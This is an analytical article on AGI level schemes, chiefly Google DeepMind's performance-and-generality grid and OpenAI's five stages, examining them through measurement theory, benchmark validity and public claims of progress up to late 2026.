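# AGI Levels: Measurement Tool or Premature Claim About Progress?

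## What AGI levels are and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but researchers disagree about what exactly the term covers. An AGI level is a named or numbered grade for an AI system, on a scheme meant to describe the path to AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such scheme in 2023, and OpenAI presented another to its staff in 2024. Defenders say the levels provide a common language and a way to track progress. Critics say they add jargon, and that numbering them suggests someone knows how far away the next level is.

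### Competing definitions of AGI

In the definition that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised among computer scientists from 2001, an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In a 2015 book, Murray Shanahan described an AGI as having no particular speciality but being able to learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a person can. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DeepMind's levels, compared these three definitions and six others.

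Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. A system that did the work of accountants, programmers and paralegals better than they do, but could not learn new skills after training, might meet OpenAI's definition and would fail Shanahan's. Each definition also has a gap. "The cognitive tasks people can typically do" leaves open which tasks and which people, as Morris and colleagues point out. Economic value provides a measure, but it misses abilities that have no clear price. It also seems to require deployment, so a capable system that the law keeps off the market might not count, because it would create no value.

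Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. Different problems call for different abilities, she says, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are not reliably correct.

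Three years later, the meaning of "AGI" is no more settled. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold.

### Why a ladder in place of a finish line

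If AGI is defined by a single threshold, people can ask only whether a system has crossed it, and the answer depends on whose definition they use. They also have no terms for the systems that fall short, which they still have to test, buy and regulate. Morris and colleagues therefore proposed a series of levels, modelled on those that engineers use for driving automation. One advantage is that rival definitions can be placed on the same scale. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view at their "Emerging" level, the Legg and Shanahan definitions at about "Competent", and OpenAI's threshold of labour replacement higher up, at "Exceptional". By 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had also moved away from the idea of a single threshold, saying in an interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

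DeepMind's scheme grades a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance). Its levels run from 0 ("No AI") to 5 ("Superhuman"). Levels 2 and above set the share of skilled adults that a general system must equal or beat on most cognitive tasks.

The Decoder lists OpenAI's five stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. The stages classify systems by type of capability, and most are defined without a comparison group.

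### What kind of scale a level is

Both schemes assign numbers to systems, and numbers can carry very different amounts of information. The standard account is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946). He defined measurement, in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he classified scales by what those rules preserve.

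On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels. In Stevens's example, a football team could swap two players' shirt numbers and lose nothing, as long as everyone knew about the swap. An ordinal scale adds order. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, and a higher number means a harder mineral, but you can't tell from the numbers whether the step from 9 to 10 is as big as the step from 1 to 2. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 because the zero point is a convention. Length and weight have a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense for them. Stevens called these ratio scales.

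He distinguishes the types of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An interval scale keeps its information under any change of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale keeps its information under any change that preserves the order.

DeepMind's levels pass only the weaker test. Renumbering them from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 leaves every definition in the scheme intact but can change the result of arithmetic on them. Suppose system A reaches level 3 in both writing and mathematics, while system B reaches level 1 in writing and level 5 in mathematics. Under the original numbers, both average 3. Under the new ones, A averages 9 and B averages 13, so B scores higher even though neither system has changed.

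Stevens conceded that psychologists often learn something by averaging ordinal scores, but he warned that the results are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. The physicist Norman Campbell was stricter and denied that ordering things amounts to measuring them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson take a looser view in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that people who use Stevens's types to design statistical software ignore old criticisms and decades of newer data analysis. The relevant point for AGI levels is that ranking them does not by itself establish the distances between them, and this holds whether or not Stevens's typology is right.

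### Reliability and construct validity

Placing a system at a level also requires evidence that it has reached that level. Psychologists assess whether such evidence is reliable, meaning that repeated tests or different raters give the same result. They separately assess construct validity, which is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a mathematics exam written in difficult English may give a pupil the same low mark every time she takes it, but the mark may mostly reflect her reading ability.

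Reliability is hard to achieve when testing AI systems because a result depends on both the model and its set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test). It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests, according to the AGI Society. A rater can't reliably reproduce either score without knowing which harness was used.

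Another difficulty is validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research, with rulers, because a benchmark measures an abstract property indirectly and there is no agreed unit for "reasoning" as there is for length. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

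In the review, two experts independently coded each of 46 papers using a shared codebook, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a system writes better than 90% of skilled adults is hardly easier.

More direct evidence comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with a knowledge benchmark. But rankings often agreed as strongly across the two labels as within them. Similarly, a statistical model that gave each AI system one underlying ability predicted its answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as a model that gave it two.

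The method's failure to separate reasoning from knowledge deserves some weight, because it can find a distinction where one exists. It clearly separated benchmarks of whether a system refuses harmful requests from benchmarks of whether it refuses harmless ones. In a further analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

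Desai and colleagues did not control for a general ability that may raise a model's scores on everything, so it is unclear whether the benchmarks fail to isolate the abilities they name or those abilities really rise together in current models. The difference matters for a scheme that grades breadth. If the benchmarks fail to isolate abilities, a system that passes ten differently named tests may have shown far fewer than ten abilities. If the abilities do rise together, a single overall grade loses less information than one might fear.

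### Classifying, measuring and forecasting

People ask AGI levels to do jobs that differ a good deal in what they demand.

Classifying a system means putting it in a category, and the categories must be clear enough that two people who know the same facts about the system choose the same one. The level numbers are only labels here and could be replaced by letters or colours. OpenAI's "agents" level, for systems that can take actions, is such a category, and it works to the extent that people agree on what counts as taking actions.

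Measurement also requires a repeatable test on which independent raters agree, and some evidence that the test captures the property the level names. DeepMind's scheme supplies part of this by specifying what kind of people to compare a system with and where the thresholds lie. But Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, and they left open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. Even classifying systems under the scheme depends on measurement that does not yet exist. Morris and colleagues describe their own placement of existing systems as approximate, and say that unambiguous classification must wait for a standard set of tasks.

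Forecasting the next step needs a known gap and a known rate of progress on top of all this. In the simplest case

time to the next level = (next threshold − present position) ÷ rate of progress.

Subtracting one level from another requires known distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't have. Dividing by a rate of progress assumes that the rate has been measured and will hold, but Morris and colleagues themselves warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear. A forecaster can get around the first problem by tracking another quantity that has proper units and working out where the next level falls on it. But the forecast is then based on that quantity, and the level is only a label for a point on its scale.

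A scheme can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Mineral hardness is a good ordinal scale, and any geologist can repeat the scratch test, but the scale can't predict when someone will find a harder mineral.

Defenders of AGI levels can argue mainly that the levels help classify systems. Companies, journalists and governments already use the word AGI, and each means something different by it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reported that OpenAI's structure excluded AGI from its commercial terms with Microsoft and left its board to decide when AGI had arrived. A scheme of levels makes speakers state how well a system performs, over what range of tasks and compared with whom, so that evidence could help settle disputes about the word. The lack of a benchmark is not a fatal objection, since somebody has to say what a test should measure before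 anyone can build it. The lack of a defined distance between levels is not fatal either. Stevens noted that most of the scales psychologists use widely and effectively are ordinal, and an ordinal scale can still record that a system has moved up.

Critics can accept much of this and still object. Their most serious objection is that levels impose a single order from less to more general intelligence, and no such order exists if Gopnik is right that abilities trade off against one another. They can also question whether the scheme has settled anything. Legg's definition left open which tasks and which people to count, and DeepMind's levels leave the same questions open in the phrases "most cognitive tasks" and "skilled adults". Finally, numbering the levels encourages people to infer how far apart they are, regardless of any caveats. Goldman made this complaint about OpenAI's stages in the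 week they became public. She wrote that the stages give the impression of systematic, metrics-based progress towards AGI, yet AGI appears nowhere on the list, and outsiders cannot know how close any stage brings the company to it.

The two sides are often talking about different uses of the levels, describing current systems and forecasting progress, and a single announcement can mix them. In July 2024 OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company was at level 1 and on the cusp of level 2. An outsider could check the claim about level 1 by trying the company's chatbot, but the claim about level 2 was a forecast. Nobody could have derived that forecast from the five levels, though it may have been a good one, since the executives could see unreleased models.

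## Google DeepMind's levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the strengths and weaknesses of the nine definitions of AGI they had compared, then designed a grid to satisfy those principles. They released their paper in November 2023, published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and were still revising it in September 2025.

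### The six principles

1. Capabilities, not processes. A system can qualify without being conscious or thinking as people do. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, but they can check whether it solved a problem.
2. Generality and performance. A definition has to cover both how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI does not require one. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
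4. Potential, not deployment. Showing that a system can do the work is enough, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Ecological validity. Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score automatically.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Each level should eventually have its own benchmarks and its own list of risks.

The grid's shape follows from the principles of measuring both generality and performance and of defining intermediate steps toward AGI. The other principles are mostly instructions for test designers.

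### The grid

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are narrow and general systems. Narrow systems do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples below come from Morris and colleagues.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
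| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson, toxicity detectors | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
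| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold | not yet achieved |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. At levels 2 to 4, that group is adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, testers would compare the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. At level 1, they would compare it with unskilled people instead. A system's rating depends a good deal on who belongs in each group.

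A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris and colleagues suggest that it might also do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. They reason that a system with a skill no human has outperforms all humans at it by definition. If so, moving up to level 5 may lengthen the list of tasks as well as raise the standard of performance.

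A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most of them, but it may fall below that on others and be Expert or even Superhuman at some. Its level therefore indicates little about its best abilities.

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name. Morris and colleagues took the new name, "Exceptional", from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The 99th-percentile threshold stayed the same. Shah and colleagues used level 4 to set the scope of their plan, not to classify an existing system, and left the novel risks of superintelligence for later work.

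### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy, or how independently a system acts, six levels separate from the grid, because people can choose to give a capable system very little freedom.

At autonomy level 0, people work without AI. At level 1 ("Tool"), a person controls the whole task and uses AI for routine parts, such as checking grammar. At level 2 ("Consultant"), AI does something substantial, such as summarizing a set of documents, but only when a person asks. At level 3 ("Collaborator"), a person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals. At level 4 ("Expert"), the AI leads the work while a person guides it or does parts of the work. At level 5 ("Agent"), the AI acts on its own.

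Morris and colleagues say that higher AGI levels "unlock" higher levels of autonomy without making them compulsory, so an examiner can ban AI from a test however capable it is. They expected full autonomy to require Exceptional AGI or ASI, and narrow systems to need better performance than general ones to unlock the same role. For instance, AI is likely to work as a consultant if it is an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one. They say this is because general systems perform unevenly, so a system at level 1 overall may well reach level 2 or 3 on the task someone needs.

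One advantage of DeepMind's scheme is that it separates autonomy from ability, so a system that only answers questions can still get full credit for what it can do. The same system would fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, however capable it was, because that definition includes "highly autonomous". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out criteria for judging claims about AGI, rates DeepMind's scheme highly on this point because anyone assessing a claim can tell exactly what role autonomy plays. The level names are less helpful, because "Expert" is level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy, so a claim that a system has reached "expert level" could mean either.

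### Where the 2023 systems were placed

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put the leading language models, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged the models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. To reach level 2, the models would have to improve on a broader set of tasks. Morris and colleagues also recommended that developers report this mixture of levels in model cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, so that users and policymakers could see where a system was weak.

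The name "Emerging AGI" is easy to misread. The Decoder's headline, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, omits the caveat that the placements were approximate, and a reader could take it to mean that ChatGPT was already a kind of AGI. Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI, one level up, best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

The rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator, shows how approximate the placements were. "Levels of AGI" estimated that it was an Expert narrow system because its images were better than most people could draw. But the Expert threshold is the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which here presumably means people who can draw, so beating most people doesn't show that a system has reached it.

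They added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best results. They concluded that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use, which is hard to reconcile with their principle that potential is enough. If one tester hired a skilled prompt writer and another recruited ordinary users, they might rate the same model a level apart even though both followed the paper.

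Some of the narrow placements are easier to defend. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. Because AlphaFold is rated on only one task, nobody has to decide which tasks count or how many it must pass.

### How many tasks are "most"?

Those decisions are unavoidable for general systems, but Morris and colleagues leave them open, along with whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory.

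"Levels of AGI" is inconsistent about the share of tasks a general system must perform. The heading of the general column refers to "a wide range" of tasks, which need not be a majority, while the rule for assigning levels requires "most" tasks. According to the discussion of testing, a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. A few lines later, the paper says the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, without committing to a number.

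An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks. A system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them, and at least the 50th percentile on 95 (including those 70). On the other 5, it does about as well as an unskilled person. It doesn't reach the 99th percentile on anything. Its level is the highest one whose threshold it meets on the required share of tasks:

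| Share of tasks required | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a majority | Expert | 70 tasks reach the 90th percentile |
| 90% | Competent | 95 tasks reach the 50th percentile, but only 70 reach the 90th |
| 98% | Emerging | only 95 tasks reach the 50th percentile |

The system and its results are the same in every row. The system is Expert if the rule requires up to 70% of tasks, Competent if it requires more than 70% and up to 95%, and Emerging if it requires more than 95%. Even if we take "a very high percentage" as the better guide, the system could be at either of two levels.

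The choice of tasks can also change the level. Suppose everyone agrees that a system must reach the 50th percentile on 90% of tasks to be Competent, and the system does so on 95 of 100. Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. If the testers add six tasks on which the system performs like an unskilled person, it reaches the 50th percentile on 95 of 106 tasks, or 89.6%, and drops to Emerging although the system has not changed.

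A compulsory task can have an even larger effect. Suppose one of the system's five weak tasks is learning a new skill. If passing that task is compulsory at every level, the system is rated Emerging no matter what share of the other tasks the rule requires. Morris and colleagues come close to endorsing such a rule when they call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but they later list whether to make such a task compulsory among the open questions.

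These ambiguities don't affect every placement. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on only 20 tasks out of 100 isn't Competent on any ordinary reading of "most". Morris and colleagues described the chatbots of 2023 in roughly this way, so they could judge fairly safely, without a benchmark, that those systems had not reached level 2. Placement is harder when a system does well on more than half of the tasks and badly on the rest, so the lack of a numerical threshold for "most" matters more as AI improves.

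### Does the ontology have to come first?

Morris and colleagues left the benchmark for later, arguing that choosing the tasks is extremely complex and should involve people from many organizations and disciplines. They aimed to clarify the ontology that a benchmark should measure, meaning the relevant properties and how they relate to one another.

This order of work is sensible because test builders who don't follow it may measure whatever is easiest to score. Bean and colleagues found contested definitions behind many existing benchmarks, which suggests that the risk is real. DeepMind's ontology also gives test builders specific guidance. It calls for leaving out robotics as a requirement, collecting results from skilled adults, including the learning of new skills, and reporting breadth as well as depth.

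The defence is weaker for the share of tasks a level requires. Test builders can reasonably work out later how to score an essay or recruit the human participants, but without a meaning for "most", "Competent AGI" is only partly defined. Two teams could accept every principle in the paper, build careful tests, and still rate the same system two levels apart.

The case for waiting for a wider group to make these choices would be stronger if there were a procedure for doing so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the scheme only partial credit on this point, because no established procedure governs how its levels or benchmarks would change. It judges that benchmark selection, certification and revision all remain linked to DeepMind. The scheme's authors changed the name "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and explained the change in a footnote, which was harmless but shows how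 revision currently works.

Publishing an ontology first should at least make it easier to build a test later. In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included Morris, Dafoe and Legg took up the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They called the levels a "first step", wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress, and profiled only hypothetical systems. They proposed comparing systems with a broad sample of adults instead of skilled adults, and reporting ten abilities separately. This is a serious attempt to build what the 2023 paper lacked, but it isn't a test for assigning the 2023 levels.

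Two and a half years is not long for a problem like this, and Burnell and colleagues expect the science to develop through repeated revision. The levels may also have helped researchers see what was missing. But although a benchmark needs an ontology first, that ontology doesn't have to consist of levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) took its list of abilities from an established psychological theory and scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a scale from 0% to 100%.

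### Placements since 2023

Few people seem to have used the grid to classify newer systems, and most of those who have used it repeated the original rating. Fortune (2024) reported in July that DeepMind's researchers had seen no level beyond Emerging achieved. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also rates systems from around 2024 as Emerging AGI, but attributes that judgement to Morris and colleagues.

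The 2025 revision of the DeepMind paper still dates its assessment of the language models to September 2023, and the examples in its table are still ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2025. Todd's 2026 essay, *Do we already have AGI?*, nevertheless cites the revision as evidence that AI had reached Emerging but not Competent AGI.

Todd also made the most detailed outside attempt to apply the idea to newer systems. He assessed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came before GPT-6 Astra. He judged them superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. But he thought they were worse than almost all humans at managing projects for more than a couple of days, visual navigation, dealing with people trying to scam them, and learning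 from long experience. He concluded that they were not yet AGI on the DeepMind definition, which he took to be the Competent level.

He may well have been right, but a list of strengths and weaknesses does not determine a level unless we also know what share of all cognitive tasks the weaknesses make up. Someone who takes "most" to mean a majority could accept Todd's whole list and still call the systems Competent. A system presumably fails even the Emerging threshold on any task where it is worse than almost all humans. If "most" means at least 98%, a system that does this badly on more than 2% of tasks doesn't qualify even for level 1, and the only level below that is "No AI".

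Other researchers adapted parts of the scheme. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) drew on the six principles but defined three levels, with the best current systems at the lowest, "Embryonic AGI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprinted the grid with an "Intermediate state" between narrow and general, suggesting that two columns seemed too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests for AI agents, reproduces DeepMind's thresholds under the heading of a "benchmark", although Morris and colleagues had said explicitly that they were not proposing one. It also treats the thresholds as degrees of generality, but in the original they grade performance.

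This borrowing is some evidence that the levels provide a common language, because it shows that people recognize the scheme and find it useful to build on. But anyone who reads "level 1" or "degree of generality" in this literature still has to check which version the writer means.

DeepMind's researchers and executives have not consistently used the grid to describe progress either. Legg, one of its co-authors, described a different scale in a December 2025 interview. Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) lists the levels paper only as further reading. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg's scale runs from "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, through "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, to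 superintelligence.

Legg also proposed a test that is much stricter about the share of tasks. A system would have to pass all typical human cognitive tasks, and teams of people with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weakness. This would settle most of the dispute about what counts as "most" tasks, but one well-chosen failure could block the claim. The test is for minimal AGI, so passing it wouldn't show that a system matches the median skilled adult.

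In January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). That fits a level below Competent, but he did not give a numbered level. In the same month, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed describing systems by profiles of their uneven abilities.

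Nobody appears to have published an assessment using the DeepMind grid that shows a general system moving from one level to the next. One possible reason is that no system has moved. The gap between an unskilled person and the median skilled adult is wide, especially if a system has to cross it on nearly every task, so a system's level on a correct scale can stay the same for years. Another possible reason is the missing benchmark. Without it, a lab that believed its model had become Competent would have no agreed way to prove it.

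DeepMind's grid has so far tracked progress poorly. By Todd's assessment, systems that can do hours of expert coding fall in the same cell as Llama 2. *A Definition of AGI* uses a finer scale that picks up more of the change. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 different scores, with GPT-5 at 57% according to Todd, although he would count neither model as Competent AGI.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the research firm Forrester announced that AI had reached a "competent" stage. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses the firm's own four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Competent AGI on Forrester's scale works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision" and carries out related tasks over several days. DeepMind's Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so a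 system that worked well only within one domain would count as narrow AI.

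## OpenAI's five stages, from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI's scheme is much simpler than DeepMind's. The company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported on it two days later, according to PYMNTS. Executives said OpenAI was at level 1 but close to level 2. A spokesperson said OpenAI planned to share the scheme with investors and others outside the company.

Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a short definition of each stage. The definitions in the table's second column come from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). Other outlets summarized the same Bloomberg report in different words, and some of their definitions are much more demanding.

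| Stage | Short definition | Other reported wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | none |
| 2: Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | Goldman: basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | systems that can take actions | PYMNTS: systems that can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | The Decoder: AI that can make new inventions |
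| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | none |

### What the stages classify

OpenAI's "Agents" and "Innovators" describe different activities, while DeepMind's "Competent" and "Expert" describe how well systems do the same tasks. A clumsy agent and an excellent one are both at level 3 on OpenAI's scale, so the scale can't show improvement from one to the other.

Level 2 comes closest to setting a standard of performance, but the standard depends on which definition is used. A system that solved everyday problems as well as the average adult would meet the short definition but probably fail the one that mentions a doctorate. Neither definition specifies which problems count as "basic".

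The gap is wider at level 3. A program that books a restaurant table meets the short definition because it takes an action. The other wording requires acting for a user over several days, which is far harder. Todd judged the leading models of early 2026 poor at managing projects of more than a couple of days, so they met the short definition, but it is doubtful that they met the other. At level 4, a pocket calculator can "aid in invention", though it can't invent anything. At level 5, an organization could be anything from a corner shop to a car manufacturer.

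No public test settles which wording applies or what a system must do to pass. Axios credited OpenAI with trying to define its goal, but warned that AI companies may only be replacing one vague term with others, since human-level reasoning could be as hard to specify as AGI.

### Where AGI would go

Goldman asked whether OpenAI would declare AGI at level 5, at level 4 when AI helped cure cancer, or at some unannounced level 6. She also asked where superintelligence belonged.

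OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, most of which involves neither inventing things nor running a whole organization. A system that did ordinary jobs better than people might therefore meet the charter's definition at level 3, while one that ran a small mail-order company by itself might reach level 5 and still fall well short of it.

Some critics argue that the upper stages may already go beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like ours but much faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a system that combines many smaller intelligences. A Reasoner that solved doctoral-level problems in seconds might count as the first, an Innovator as the second, and an AI organization as the third.

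OpenAI could reply that its stages describe systems only as capable as the people or organizations they replace. That would avoid the problem but weaken the claim that the stages are levels. An AI scientist and an AI company that both performed at a human standard would be two applications of AI, and it isn't obvious why one should rank above the other.

### Claims to have reached a stage

In September 2024, OpenAI launched beta versions of o1, a family of models trained through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The Rundown AI reported that Altman placed o1 at level 2 at a T-Mobile investor event that month. The available evidence was a set of benchmark results. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reported that the models earned outstanding marks in mathematics, science and coding, including on GPQA Diamond, a test of biology, chemistry and physics.

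Those scores are reasonable evidence that o1 could answer hard technical questions, but weaker evidence that it could solve problems in general. OpenAI had also published no passing score for level 2, so outsiders couldn't tell which scores would have counted against Altman's claim.

Altman also compared o1 to GPT-2, an early and weak language model, and expected the reasoning equivalent of GPT-4 to follow. By his account, then, level 2 covers everything from a first rough attempt at reasoning to something far better. It is therefore easy to announce that a system has reached level 2, but readers learn little from that about how good the system is.

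His remarks about agents soon afterwards were forecasts, not claims that OpenAI had reached level 3. At the T-Mobile event he said level 3 could follow "relatively quickly". In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Fortune, 2025).

An early OpenAI claim about discovery was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, explained that he marks a problem as "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful and might well count as aiding invention, but GPT-5 had not discovered the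 solutions itself.

A few weeks later, OpenAI forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It soon claimed bigger discoveries than it had forecast for 2026. In May 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in a plane. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed, and OpenAI said each advance resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. In September it claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on that problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

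The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. If many of the results hold up, they are much better evidence for level 4 than the o1 benchmarks were for level 2, whether or not OpenAI uses the label.

### Do the stages come in order?

If the stages form an ordinal scale for individual systems, a system at one level should also have the abilities of the levels below. AlphaFold doesn't fit that pattern. It meets the short definition of level 4 because its predictions of protein structure help biologists make discoveries, but it can't hold a conversation, solves only one kind of problem, and doesn't act for a user.

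A defender could fairly restrict the stages to general-purpose systems, since they describe a path to AGI, although the short definitions don't include this restriction. Even so, human workers show that the activities have no necessary order. Many people can work independently for days but can't solve problems at doctoral level. People without doctorates also run grocery stores and taxi companies, so an organization can do its work without level 2 problem-solving, let alone invention.

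AI could still follow this order for engineering reasons. Altman argued in 2024 that better reasoning would speed up the arrival of agents (McKay, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*). Plausibly, a system that reasons badly will go wrong when it has to take many steps by itself. The step from agents to innovators is harder to defend, and OpenAI's announcements in autumn 2026 are a test of it.

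OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation and published 722 manuscripts containing the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published about one group of results for every eleven problems, but this isn't a success rate, because it may have left out correct results it thought minor. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science.

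OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September report on how its researchers use coding agents, provides contrasting evidence. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Taken at face value, the two announcements suggest that OpenAI's AI was producing new mathematics while its agents still often needed help to finish a day's work.

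#### How far anyone has checked the mathematics

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such a proof, citing OpenAI's repository. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

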